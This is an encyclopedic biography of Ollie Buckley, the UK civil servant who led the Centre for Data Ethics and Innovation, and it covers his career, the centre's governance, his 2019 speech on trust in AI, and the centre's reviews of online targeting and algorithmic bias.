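# Ollie Buckley: UK civil servant and first executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

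## Buckley's early government career and the creation of the centre

Ollie (Oliver) Buckley is a consultant on artificial intelligence (AI) and technology policy and a former UK civil servant. He was the first executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI, "the centre"), which the UK government set up in 2018 to advise it on the governance of data and AI. He held the post until 2021. The centre later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

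The post mattered partly because the centre could not make rules, fine companies or order anyone to hand over information. Its influence depended on whether ministers, regulators and firms found its advice worth taking. A board of outside experts was responsible for that advice, and the executive director ran the staff who did the research, prepared the drafts and managed the money.

### From strategy consulting to data policy

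The main source for Buckley's earlier career is *Oliver Buckley*, a profile by the Centre for Science and Policy, the University of Cambridge institute where he was once a policy fellow. He took a degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and became a strategy consultant. He worked at Monitor Group (now Monitor Deloitte), where he advised foreign governments and large multinationals, according to an older Centre for Science and Policy page.

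In 2010 Buckley joined the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. He started as a senior policy adviser in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, working first on social care and then on social action (volunteering and community projects). Social action was part of the Big Society, David Cameron's plan to hand more public tasks to charities and local groups.

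He moved into data policy as deputy director for policy and international in the data group of the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office unit for digital government. There he led work on what the profile calls "a new social contract between the citizen and state on data", presumably one in which people accept wider official use of their records in return for protections or a say. He also worked to advance open data (government datasets published for anyone to reuse) and open government more broadly.

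The group had limited authority over the rest of Whitehall. GDS's *What's happening with data* (2015), which introduced Paul Maltby as the new head of the data work, described a small team and said GDS did not want to build "a data empire". Policy and controls would stay at the centre of government, while departments would keep managing their own data. Maltby's team had to persuade departments to manage that data well and use it.

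Much of the open government work ran through National Action Plans. Members of the Open Government Partnership, which the UK and seven other countries founded in 2011, publish these plans every two years after working on them with civil society groups. The UK government's *Open data, open working, open government* (2016) is a progress report on the plan for 2013 to 2015. The plan's results included a public register of the people who ultimately own and control UK companies, and a code requiring councils to publish data on matters such as parking revenue and grants. In the next plan, for 2016 to 2018, the government promised better data on its contracts and open registers of basic facts, such as which schools and local authorities exist. Buckley was one of many officials who worked on this government-wide agenda.

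### The Digital Charter

In spring 2018 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took over data policy from GDS, a move that some critics saw as a downgrading of digital government, according to Computer Weekly's *Roger Taylor, chair, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. Buckley made the same move, becoming deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics at DCMS.

The UK government's *Digital Charter* (2018) defined the charter as a rolling programme to "agree norms and rules for the online world and put them into practice". Despite its name, it was not a legal document. The government had promised it in the 2017 Queen's speech, and Theresa May, then prime minister, presented it at Davos in January 2018, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Government sets out further details of Digital Charter*. It was based on the idea that people should have the same rights,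 and meet the same standards of behaviour, online as offline. Sometimes that would take only a shift in expectations, and sometimes new standards or a change in the law.

By April 2019 the UK government's *Digital Charter* covered a code of practice for social media companies, a security code for internet-connected devices, a planned legal duty of care over online harms, and the centre. Few people would object to its six broad principles, such as that the internet should be free and open and that companies and others should respect personal data. A House of Lords committee supported the principles but found them insufficient, and proposed ten of its own in the UK Parliament's *Regulating in a digital world*.

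The charter also went into the UK's 2019–21 open government plan, where it built on two open data commitments from the 2016–18 plan. Independent reviewers, whose assessment appears in the Open Government Partnership's *Digital Charter (UK0091)*, rated the charter's potential impact as minor. They could not tell how the government would build openness into the new centre, whose senior professionals had no clear strategy for reaching people without a professional interest in the subject. The reviewers later rated progress as substantial, pointing to the centre's surveys and focus groups.

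### From Budget announcement to terms of reference

The idea of the centre predated the charter. The 2017 Conservative manifesto included a commitment on data ethics, and that year the Royal Society and the British Academy called for a body to oversee data governance. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics* (2017) gave the two academies part of the credit for what followed.

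Philip Hammond, the chancellor, announced the centre on 22 November 2017. The Treasury's *Autumn Budget 2017* called it a "world-first advisory body" that would help "lay the foundations for AI adoption", and cited an estimate that AI could raise GDP by 10% by 2030. The trade magazine Construction Management reported an allocation of £9 million. The plan included ethics largely to support growth, on the reasoning that people and companies would adopt AI faster if they trusted the rules around it.

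On 13 June 2018 Matt Hancock, the secretary of state at DCMS, confirmed Roger Taylor as chair. Taylor had co-founded Dr Foster, a health data company, and helped lead Ofqual, England's exams regulator. In the same announcement, *Huge boost to UK's data capability*, DCMS asked for views on what the centre should do and began recruiting its staff.

DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) proposed that the centre look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, work out and promote good practice, and advise the government on where to act. It suggested six initial themes: targeting, fairness, transparency, liability, access to data, and intellectual property. DCMS ruled out making the centre a regulator, arguing that regulators already oversaw the sectors where companies used data and AI, and that any new powers should probably go to them.

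More than 100 organisations and individuals replied over twelve weeks. Most were in favour, but some businesses thought the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities, campaign groups and academics asked whether a body with close links to industry could challenge unethical practice. In its reply, DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government told both groups much the same thing, that clear ethical guidelines give firms the confidence to innovate and good governance makes innovation serve the public. This argument is plausible where uncertainty about the rules holds a company back, but much less helpful where a practice is profitable because it works against the people whose data it uses. The government did accept that the centre should watch for conflicts of interest, and DCMS had already acknowledged in June that the centre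 might have to spell out trade-offs.

The government described its changes to the June proposals as limited. Some of them still mattered for how the centre would work:

- The draft terms of reference had included "setting high-level ethical principles" for data and AI. The final terms did not.
- Under the draft, the centre was to report regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. Under the final plan it would send an annual report to the secretary of state, who would lay it before Parliament.
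- Ministers had offered to respond to recommendations once a year. They now promised a reply to each substantive recommendation within six months.
- In June the chair was to set the centre's direction "in dialogue with" the secretary of state. By November the chair had to agree the annual work programme with the secretary of state.

The centre gained faster responses from ministers, who also got more control over its work. They had already commissioned its first two reviews, on online targeting and algorithmic bias, in the 2018 Budget. They rejected calls for the centre to run large public education campaigns and put off giving it a statutory footing until after an interim phase.

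### Who decided what

Jeremy Wright, Hancock's successor, named eleven board members in November 2018. DCMS had held an open competition over the summer, and the appointments were for two years from 26 November, according to the UK government's *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller came from universities. Kriti Sharma of the software company Sage and Edwina Dunn, co-founder of the customer data firm Dunnhumby, came from business. Others had experience as regulators, including Patricia Hodgson, a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom. The bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, was also a member.

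Ministers controlled the centre's funding and appointments, and agreed its work programme each year. They could reject its recommendations but had to reply to them. Taylor chaired the board and answered to the secretary of state for the centre's performance. The board oversaw the centre's work and was accountable for its recommendations.

Buckley's staff reported to the centre's board, but they were DCMS civil servants, and the centre was not legally separate from the department. They were preparing independent advice on government policy while working for the department that made much of that policy. As executive director, Buckley could shape much of the centre's work because he brought the board its papers, plans and budget, but he never had the final say on its recommendations.

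The public record does not show when or how Buckley was appointed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's minutes of its first board meeting, on 10 December 2018, list him among "CDEI staff and consultants". At the next meeting he gave an update as head of the team. By July 2019 his title was executive director, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019).

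### The first board meetings and the 2019 strategy

The board met for the first time at the London offices of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, and spent much of the morning on procedure. Members agreed to make decisions by simple majority, with a quorum of two-thirds of the board. They chose to publish agendas and minutes but keep their papers private, so that staff could give them candid advice. They also decided to hold an open session at about two meetings a year.

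Buckley outlined a general approach to projects in which the centre would work with partners, bring in outside experts and publish results throughout instead of saving them all for a final report. He presented the budget for the rest of the financial year, including proposals for public engagement, outside research and an independent website, and the board approved the spending. He also returned to an earlier discussion about a framework of ethical principles for the centre's work.

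This was close to the task that ministers had just removed from the terms of reference. The board did not try to restore it in full. In December it asked that the strategy consider a framework that built on existing thinking, and warned against ranking principles in the abstract. At its next meeting, on 31 January 2019, members agreed that the centre should adopt and adapt other people's principles rather than write new ones, according to the centre's minutes. This was sensible, since many sets of AI principles already existed, but it postponed the harder question of what to do when two accepted principles conflict.

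Buckley also brought to the January meeting a draft framework agreement on how the centre and DCMS would work together. His team had written it with the DCMS officials who sponsored the centre. Members were broadly content but thought six months was too long for the government to take to answer a recommendation. They understood that the period for parliamentary select committees was three months, and told the staff to ask DCMS for the same. They also wanted stronger language in the strategy about the centre's independence from government.

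The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published its *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* in March 2019. In it, the centre undertook to apply "generally-accepted public values and principles", such as privacy, fairness and accountability, and to point out where society had not yet reached a settled view. It divided its work between in-depth reviews and an Analyse and Anticipate function, which would scan for new risks and opportunities and produce shorter studies. A third team would handle operations, public engagement and planning for a statutory footing.

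Public engagement was a large part of the plan. Taylor had told Computer Weekly that if the centre had one objective, it was to make people feel they had some agency over these technologies. The strategy provided for public workshops in each review, with particular effort to include marginalised groups.

The staff and board would choose further projects by working through nine questions, including how worried the public was about an issue, whether anyone else was already working on it, and how far the work fitted the priorities of DCMS and the wider government. To assess its results, the centre would track whether government, industry and regulators took up its advice and changed what they did. Interim reports on both reviews were due by July 2019, four months after the strategy appeared.

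## The 2019 speech on public trust in AI

On 2 July 2019 Buckley spoke to finance professionals in the City of London at the launch of a report on AI and financial customers by the law firm Pinsent Masons and the industry body Innovate Finance. The speech is known through the Global Government Forum, whose reporter attended, and is the fullest public statement of Buckley's own views found so far. According to Podchaser, he was also a guest with Maria Axente of the accountancy firm PwC on "E for Ethics", a podcast episode about innovation, regulation and unconscious bias. Neither the report of the speech nor the podcast's description mentions advanced AI or catastrophic risk, so his views on those subjects can't be inferred from them.

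### The argument

Buckley began with the trade-offs that AI creates by making new things possible. Once software can search millions of transactions for signs of addiction, for example, banks have to decide whether they should use it.

He then called trust "the lifeblood of financial services" and said it was fragile. The UK would need public trust to get the full benefits of AI, he said, and it would be a problem if people came to "suspect that these technologies are working against them, instead of for them". Finally, he argued that Britain had become a global financial centre in large part because of its regulation, and that by governing AI in finance equally well it could "set a standard for the rest of the world".

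The argument from trade-offs to trust is weaker than it sounds, because trust makes a decision easier to carry out but doesn't help a bank decide what to do. The comparison with financial regulation also makes the centre look a little stronger than it was, since it had none of a regulator's powers. The UK hoped to set a standard abroad, but by July 2019 the OECD, a European Commission expert group and Singapore's data protection authority had all issued principles or frameworks for AI. That hope was probably more realistic in particular markets, such as insurance, where the UK had the largest industry in Europe.

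### Gambling and the bank

Buckley asked his audience to suppose that banks could identify vulnerable customers from their transactions, and gambling addicts from their pattern of online spending. He asked whether the banks should step in to protect these customers or whether that would be "a gross infringement of personal privacy", but he did not answer the question.

Much depends on what the bank does next. It might offer to block payments to betting sites, which the customer could refuse. It might also cut the customer's overdraft or turn down a mortgage application, which protects the bank at least as much as the customer. The bank could base either response on the same prediction, and some of the people identified would be regular gamblers who could afford their losses. Asking for consent first would address part of the privacy objection, though the people in most trouble may be the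 least likely to give it.

Experts whom the centre later consulted also found this hard. The centre's *AI Barometer Report* (2020), a study of AI in five sectors that Buckley had announced in the speech, listed support for vulnerable consumers as a promising use of AI in finance. But it classed helping vulnerable people "while preserving autonomy" as one of the harder benefits to achieve, and cited technology to protect them as an example of where evidence of effects was lacking.

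Recent polling suggests that the public would draw a distinction here too. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026. Three-quarters trusted banks and other financial institutions at least a fair amount to keep personal data safe, level with the NHS at the top of the list (DSIT, 2026). While 77% were comfortable with businesses in general using data to make better decisions and deliver services, only 54% were comfortable with businesses using it to uncover patterns and trends. Looking for addicts in payment records is a search for patterns, so people who trust a bank to guard their data may not want it to draw conclusions about them.

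### Insurance and the pooling of risk

Buckley's other example was insurance. If better prediction lowers premiums for some people and makes them prohibitive for others, he asked, "is that okay and in what circumstances?"

A hypothetical insurer covers 100 people, of whom 90 have expected claims of £200 a year and ten have expected claims of £2,200, making £40,000 in total. Leaving aside running costs and profit, if the insurer cannot tell the customers apart, it charges everyone £400, and each of the 90 pays £200 towards the costs of the ten. If it can predict everyone's risk perfectly, it charges £200 to each of the 90 and £2,200 to each of the ten. Better prediction shifts £18,000 of the cost onto the ten, but total expected claims are still £40,000 because nobody's risk has fallen.

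A single insurer that disliked this result would struggle to avoid it. If it kept charging £400 while a rival offered the 90 customers a policy for £250, those customers would leave, and the insurer would keep only the ten who each cost £2,200.

Good but imperfect prediction causes a different problem. Suppose the insurer's model flags 20 people, the ten with high expected claims and ten low-risk people who resemble them. The average expected claim in the flagged group is £1,200, so all 20 pay that amount. The ten low-risk people now pay six times what their own risk justifies, and they may be unable to find out why.

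Buckley's test of whether a technology is working for people or against them gives no single answer here, because accurate pricing works for the 90 and against the ten, even though both groups could fully understand it. The speech as reported does not cover who should decide between the two groups, or at what point a premium becomes prohibitive.

Ten weeks later, in its *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on personal insurance, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation defended accuracy more firmly than the speech had. It argued that low-risk customers could reasonably call it unfair to go on paying for others, and that new data could help people whom insurers had wrongly treated as risky, such as careful young drivers. But it also noted that people can change how they drive but often cannot change a medical condition, and that pooling might become impractical if enough customers found cover unaffordable.

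The centre suggested that insurers audit their data and algorithms for discrimination, explain in plain terms how they use customers' data, and consider making individual board members responsible for AI. It also thought the government should consider whether to step in so that people had adequate access to insurance. It made no formal recommendations, and left the industry and the public to decide what pricing was acceptable.

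The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Reflecting on the CDEI’s Snapshot on AI & Personal Insurance* (2020) reported that by February 2020 insurers were increasingly interested in agreeing ground rules, with support from the Chartered Insurance Institute, but that there had been no meaningful engagement with the public. It said "your guess is as good as mine" about where the public's limits lay.

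The post did point to a useful precedent, a 2001 moratorium in which British insurers agreed not to use genetic test results to set prices. It later became a code for all members of their trade association. A shared rule solves the problem of the lone insurer in the example above, because no rival can use the forbidden information to take the customers who are cheaper to insure. The drawback is that people who know they have a bad result can buy extra cover at the ordinary price.

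### Facial recognition

Buckley also called facial recognition a "hot topic" for the centre and expected final recommendations before spring 2020. In September 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) was still promising a paper and follow-up work. In the paper, published on 28 May 2020, the centre declined to give a final opinion on whether the existing rules were good enough.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Snapshot Paper* (2020) on facial recognition is most useful for its discussion of errors. The Metropolitan Police had set its live system to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by. Even an error rate this low can produce more false matches than true ones, because almost everyone in a crowd is absent from the watchlist. In the force's trials, the software made 42 matches. Human operators rejected 16 as not credible. Officers lost four people in the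 crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person.

The centre said it expected police forces to be open about where they used live facial recognition, how people were put on watchlists and who approved each deployment. It also supported minimum safeguards before every rollout. It was less concerned about the law, citing a 2019 High Court ruling that the legal framework for South Wales Police's use of the technology was clear and sufficient. But in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found the force's use unlawful, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

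The centre was more worried about shops and property developers, because data protection law was the only major regulation that limited them and its exact requirements were unclear. The centre promised to look closely at private use in the following months, but no separate paper on the subject is known.

DIGIT reported that in a 2025 national survey, 39% of people were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. The centre had noted in 2020 that the accuracy of most systems varied by ethnicity, sex and age, and that they were often less accurate for Black and Asian faces. Some of this distrust may therefore be justified, and a campaign to reassure people would be the wrong response to it.

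### Does adoption depend on trust?

Duan (2020), writing on police use of facial recognition, distinguishes trust, which is something the truster does, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of whoever they rely on. Either can change without the other. A company can win trust with good advertising without changing its product, and a regulator can make a product safer without any customer noticing. Buckley's warning about suspicion concerned trust, while his praise of good governance was closer to trustworthiness. He seems to have assumed that trustworthiness would bring trust.

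The AI Barometer appeared to support Buckley's view on trust. More than 100 experts compared risks in pairs, judging which was more likely or more damaging, and then discussed the results in workshops. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation concluded that poor data, uncoordinated policy and a lack of transparency all contributed to "a more fundamental brake on innovation – public distrust". People who distrusted AI would not use it or share their data, and companies would hold back for fear of a row.

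This is evidence of what experts believed about the public, which is weaker than evidence from the public. The experts' rankings also suggest that some distrust was deserved, since they rated bias, unexplained decisions and the failure of consent among the highest risks across sectors. They listed excessive trust in AI tools as a risk too. Yet the first remedy the centre suggested for low trust was public education. The second was to fix problems with the workforce and with organisations' data governance, which is more likely to produce justified trust.

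Surveys since then partly support the adoption claim. In polling for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025), 38% of UK adults named lack of trust in AI content as a barrier to using generative AI, making it the most commonly named barrier. Only 26% of weekly users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who did not use it. The institute says that trust and use increase each other. That is plausible, but one survey cannot show how much trust increases use and how much use increases trust.

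People also use AI without trusting it much. By early 2026, 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to DSIT, although 74% of all adults worried that its information might be inaccurate. Among online respondents who had not used it, the most common reason was that they preferred to do things without AI (44%), ahead of worries about privacy or security (33%) and accuracy (31%). In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, half of Britons admitted to using AI tools that they did not fully trust, and 74% did not trust the output enough to use it unchecked. On this evidence, trust affects how people use AI at least as much as whether they use it. Buckley spoke of the "full benefits", which is compatible with people using AI cautiously, but a strong version of his claim, that a distrustful public will avoid AI, looks wrong for chatbots.

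Buckley's own examples were systems that people rarely choose, unlike chatbots, such as the models that price their insurance or read their bank statements. People who distrust such a model can withhold data, change provider or press for new laws. New laws have wide support. About 80% of adults in DSIT's survey agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025), 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. People's predictions of their own comfort are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Buckley's belief that trust and good regulation go together.

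### The forum on AI in finance

Buckley came back to financial services in 2020, as an observer at a forum on AI. Its participants included the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates how financial firms treat their customers), banks, insurers, technology companies and academics. The minutes in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2020) list him at the first meeting, on 12 October, and those in its *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* (2021) list him at the meeting on 26 February 2021. The first meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Neither set of minutes attributes any remark to Buckley.

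Members at the first meeting had little interest in more principles. Regulators and governments had already published plenty, mostly on the same topics, and firms wanted practical guidance on applying them. The members did not agree on whether AI needed its own framework for managing risk.

The second meeting was about data. James Dipple-Johnstone of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened by saying that public confidence was key to the adoption of AI, a point similar to the one Buckley made in 2019. Members then discussed a framework for auditing AI, which they thought could reassure firms about their own systems and help build wider trust. They knew of no established best practice, and did not settle whether auditors should examine the model, the data or both, or who should write the framework.

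## The reviews of online targeting and algorithmic bias

Ministers chose the subjects of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's two reviews, and its board approved the reports. Buckley's recorded part was mostly finding staff and getting the reports published. According to the centre's minutes, he told the board in June 2019 that the centre was advertising for a technical contractor to work on bias and for someone on loan from Ofcom. The minutes of the next meeting show that the Ofcom official was by then helping with the targeting review, and that Buckley had spoken at a Chatham House event on public trust and the future of work. In January 2020 he briefed members on the targeting report's launch. The review teams presented the findings, and the minutes record no opinion on them from Buckley.

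According to the centre's minutes, Buckley stressed in April 2019 that it needed to prepare for a statutory footing, which could have given it powers to demand information. Members thought the planned Online Harms Bill might provide one. In July they told DCMS that they wanted it soon, but an official replied that the department would first need a detailed proposal. Both reviews therefore went ahead without such powers. The minutes for January 2019 record that when members asked how the bias team would get data and algorithms, they were told it would form partnerships with organisations that had them.

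### Online targeting

A targeting system records what people click on and watch, compares them with similar users, and predicts what will hold their attention. It shows them that content and uses their response to improve the next prediction. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Online targeting*, published on 4 February 2020, examined the two main uses of these systems, personalised advertising and content recommendations, on social media, video platforms and search engines.

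The centre commissioned a research summary led by David Beer of York University, issued an open call for evidence, interviewed platforms and reviewed the powers of eight regulators. It also ran public workshops across the UK and a survey with the polling company Ipsos MORI. Some sessions were for young people, people in financial difficulty and people with mental health problems, according to the centre's minutes.

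Most workshop participants liked the convenience of targeting and did not want it stopped. They became more worried as they learned how it worked, and even those who called themselves "data savvy" were shocked by how common and sophisticated it was. When the researchers asked them to change their settings on major platforms, most struggled and some failed completely. Computer Weekly reported that 36% of people in the survey felt they had meaningful control over targeting and 29% trusted platforms to target them responsibly. Sixty-one per cent wanted an independent regulator to oversee it, while 17% preferred self-regulation.

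People also cared a lot about who was targeting them and why. In the survey, 82% would accept the NHS targeting people to encourage them to get a flu jab, but only 19% would accept a gambling company targeting people likely to bet. A single rule about which data companies may use would not account for this difference.

The workshops are probably better evidence than the survey about what people want from regulation, because few people knew much about targeting beforehand. Only 7% of survey respondents expected systems to use information about whom they interacted with online. But workshop participants who had spent hours with experts were no longer typical of the public. Their views also moved in both directions. Many first wanted to ban extreme or unreliable content, then changed their minds when they considered who would decide what to ban.

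The centre concluded that existing regulation left large gaps. Data protection law relies heavily on consent, but someone can agree to the use of their data and still get a feed that harms them. The Electoral Commission could not make platforms reveal how campaigns targeted their advertisements, and the largest fine it could impose was £20,000. The platforms also held most of the evidence. A French government team working with Facebook complained that after three months "we had nothing tangible".

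The centre admitted that the evidence for many of the supposed harms, such as political polarisation, was contested. It proposed no specific restrictions on targeting, and most of its main recommendations were ways of finding out what the systems did:

- The planned online harms regulator should oversee targeting through a code of practice. Platforms would have to assess the risks of their systems, record their decisions and explain them.
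- The regulator should be able to give independent experts secure access to platforms' data for audits. The centre suggested copying the Financial Conduct Authority's power to require reports from "skilled persons", outside specialists who examine a firm.
- The regulator should also be able to make platforms open their data to independent researchers on questions of major public interest, such as social media's effect on mental health. A separate expert body could judge each request, weighing the value of the research against users' privacy and the platform's commercial interests.

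It also recommended public archives of political advertisements, of advertisements for jobs, credit and housing, and of those for age-restricted products.

### What the Online Safety Act took up

The government would almost certainly have created an online regulator without the centre. Its 2019 Online Harms White Paper had already proposed a legal duty of care, an independent regulator and annual transparency reports. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was already studying online platforms, and the centre submitted its targeting report to that study in its *Response to Interim Report* (2020). The centre's contribution was to argue that the new regulator should examine how platforms spread content as well as the content itself, and that outsiders should be able to check this.

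The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Two year review* (2021) said the government had adopted "the spirit of these recommendations" in its draft Online Safety Bill, which was a fair description of the provisions on oversight. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, requires platforms to consider their algorithms when they assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom, the regulator under the Act, can carry out audits, commission reports from skilled persons and require platforms to demonstrate how an algorithm works. These powers closely resemble the centre's proposals, but the French team had also called for experts to study platforms' algorithms, so the centre was not necessarily responsible for them.

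The Act gave researchers much less, requiring Ofcom only to report on their access to data, which it did in July 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which became law in June, allows ministers to make regulations requiring platforms to provide access. Researchers' rights therefore depend on what those regulations contain, more than five years after the centre recommended a direct power to require access.

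The Online Safety Act is also narrower than the centre wanted. Its specific duties on paid advertising concern fraud, and it does not require the public archives. In 2022 ministers dropped planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, which removed much of what the Act would have done about concerns such as polarisation.

The centre had also recommended formal coordination between the online harms regulator, the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office. Ofcom and those two bodies launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The centre listed the forum among the developments that followed its advice. However, the targeting report had noted that the three regulators had been formalising their joint work for several years, so the centre probably encouraged work already under way. The forum remains voluntary,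 and each member keeps its own powers.

### Algorithmic bias

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the second report, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, on 27 November 2020. The review covered significant decisions about individuals in policing, local government, financial services and recruitment. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh led a survey of the research. The centre took evidence from the public and interviewed financial and recruitment companies. It also commissioned work on policing from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, and on technical remedies from the AI company Faculty.

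The centre found clear evidence that algorithms could produce biased decisions, but much less evidence on whether they were more or less biased than the people they replaced. The largest cause was probably human bias in the data from which algorithms learned. Deleting protected characteristics, such as sex or race, from that data often fails to remove the bias.

Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on past decisions in which its managers usually rejected applicants with career breaks. The employer removes applicants' sex from the data. Of 100 men and 100 equally able women who apply, 10 men and 40 women have had a break. If the model copies the managers and rejects everyone with a break, it turns down 10% of the men and 40% of the women, so the career break acts as a proxy for sex. Removing career breaks from the data too may not help much if the model can find similar information elsewhere,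 such as in a record of part-time work.

The employer also no longer has the information it needs to compare the two rejection rates. The centre found that organisations often lacked data on protected characteristics, partly because they wrongly believed that data protection law stopped them from collecting or using it. It asked the government and regulators for clear guidance on how to use such data to find bias and which ways of correcting it were lawful, since some could be unlawful positive discrimination.

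Even with good data, an organisation has to decide what it means by fairness. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or apply the same limit on predicted risk to everyone. If predicted risk differs between the groups, the bank generally cannot do both. The centre argued that data scientists should not make such choices alone, and that an organisation's leaders remain accountable for its decisions whether people or algorithms make them.

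The four sectors had different problems. Recruiters were adopting new tools quickly without a clear shared understanding of how to use them fairly. Banks had long experience with data but disagreed about how to test for bias. The centre found that UK police used few predictive tools and that no national body had full responsibility for them. In local government, some groups appeared too often in council records, which could distort predictions about who needed help or intervention. Predictions about very small groups could also have high error rates because there was little data about them.

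In polling for the review before the summer of 2020, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to support decisions about them, and only 19% of that group objected in principle to a "fair and accurate" algorithm. By October the figures were 62% and 23%. These results suggest that the public was fairly relaxed about such algorithms, but they provide little evidence of support for the systems that organisations actually use, because the question assumed the fairness and accuracy that a worried person would doubt.

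The centre made 17 recommendations. The most important was a duty on public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Public bodies would have to explain why they used the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the wider decision and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The centre also called for better guidance on the Equality Act 2010, minimum ethical standards in government contracts, and enough capacity at the Equality and Human Rights Commission to investigate algorithmic discrimination. It saw a need for standards and assurance services, but not yet for a new regulator or primary legislation.

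### Criticism and the transparency standard

In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), one of the review's three independent advisers welcomed many of its conclusions but wrote that the report "does not go far enough". The adviser blamed terms of reference built around "bias", a word people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020) contained a version of the same response.

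The centre had already answered part of this in the review, where it argued that organisations should examine the whole decision-making process, because studying an algorithm alone could not show whether the outcome was fair. According to the centre's minutes, board members had also asked in September for the report to make clear that an unbiased system is not necessarily fair or ethical. The centre held that existing law should have a chance to work first, and that Parliament might need to legislate if it failed.

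The Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police gave this some support. The court held that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias, even though there was no evidence that the software was biased. Existing law could therefore require public bodies to check for bias. But someone had to bring a case first, which is hard for people who do not know that an algorithm has affected them. The adviser's criticism is strongest on this point, and the centre's best answer to it was the proposed transparency duty.

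The centre's delay in publishing the review is harder to defend. It had expected to publish in spring 2020, but in March the board postponed the review because of the pandemic. The centre's minutes show that members still wanted it ready for release at any point, once they had approved a final version and staff had finished a few conversations. In August, with the review still unpublished, protests forced the government to abandon grades that an algorithm had helped set for exams cancelled during the pandemic. Roger Taylor, the centre's chair, also chaired Ofqual, the regulator responsible for that algorithm. The review did not cover education, so publishing it earlier might not have prevented the episode, but the centre missed the chance to advise public bodies beforehand.

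The transparency recommendation had the clearest practical result. After the review, the centre worked with the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office and the research company BritainThinks to ask members of the public what they wanted to know about public-sector algorithms. The government published the first version of what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. The centre deserves substantial credit, though the government's National Data Strategy had promised work on algorithmic transparency two months before the review appeared.

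In February 2024 the government said it would make the standard mandatory for central government departments. By January 2025 public bodies had published only 33 records, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the low total. The requirement is government policy, not a statutory duty, and it does not cover local councils or police forces, although the centre had studied both. It improves on having no common record but falls well short of the obligation the centre proposed for the whole public sector.

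### The pandemic and the move to partnerships

On 19 March 2020 the board met by video for the first time since the government had told people to work from home. Buckley went through the pandemic's likely effects on staff welfare, recruitment and current projects, and said DCMS might move some of his staff to other work. He also said the centre was looking for ways to help with the wider response. Members agreed to hold back major publications and concentrate on the pandemic.

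By the end of April Buckley was describing changes to the team under a "Covid-first approach", according to the centre's minutes. Some of his staff were working inside NHSX, the unit then responsible for the health service's digital technology. The centre was also supporting the ethics advisory board for NHSX's contact-tracing app, which was meant to warn people who had been near an infected person. Other staff started a public repository of the ways organisations were using AI and data against the virus.

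The ethics board did not last long. In June the government abandoned the original app for one built on technology from Apple and Google. In July James Wilson, a professor who advised the National Data Guardian, the health service's data watchdog, told its panel that the board had asked relevant questions and set out sound principles but had "faced a number of challenges", according to the minutes (National Data Guardian, 2020).

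The centre later cited the app as a success, pointing to more than 20 million downloads and an estimate that it had prevented almost 600,000 infections. Those figures are for the replacement app. They are good evidence that contact tracing by phone helped, but they do not measure how much the centre's advice contributed.

The pandemic sped up a move towards partnerships that had already begun. In December 2019 the board agreed that the centre should do more work with partners on sharing data across the public sector, according to the centre's minutes. By May 2020 staff were planning partnerships separately from longer policy reviews. At that month's meeting Buckley reported that people were returning from NHSX, announced a poll on public attitudes to data ethics, and explained how the centre would seek money in the autumn Spending Review, according to the minutes. Members wanted the bid to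 show how the centre could help with economic recovery and with leaving the European Union.

Working inside projects gave the centre a chance to change them before they reached the public, but it also made independence harder. Members had recognised this in 2019, when they warned that joint work with bodies such as NHSX needed careful thought. In September 2020 they agreed that the centre should make more use of its freedom to choose partners and set terms. Two months later, while discussing the centre's work with Bristol City Council on data governance, they asked whether working with an organisation meant endorsing everything it was trying to do. They thought the centre should be prepared to advise a partner to stop a project, and asked for stronger recommendations in the Bristol report, according to the centre's minutes.

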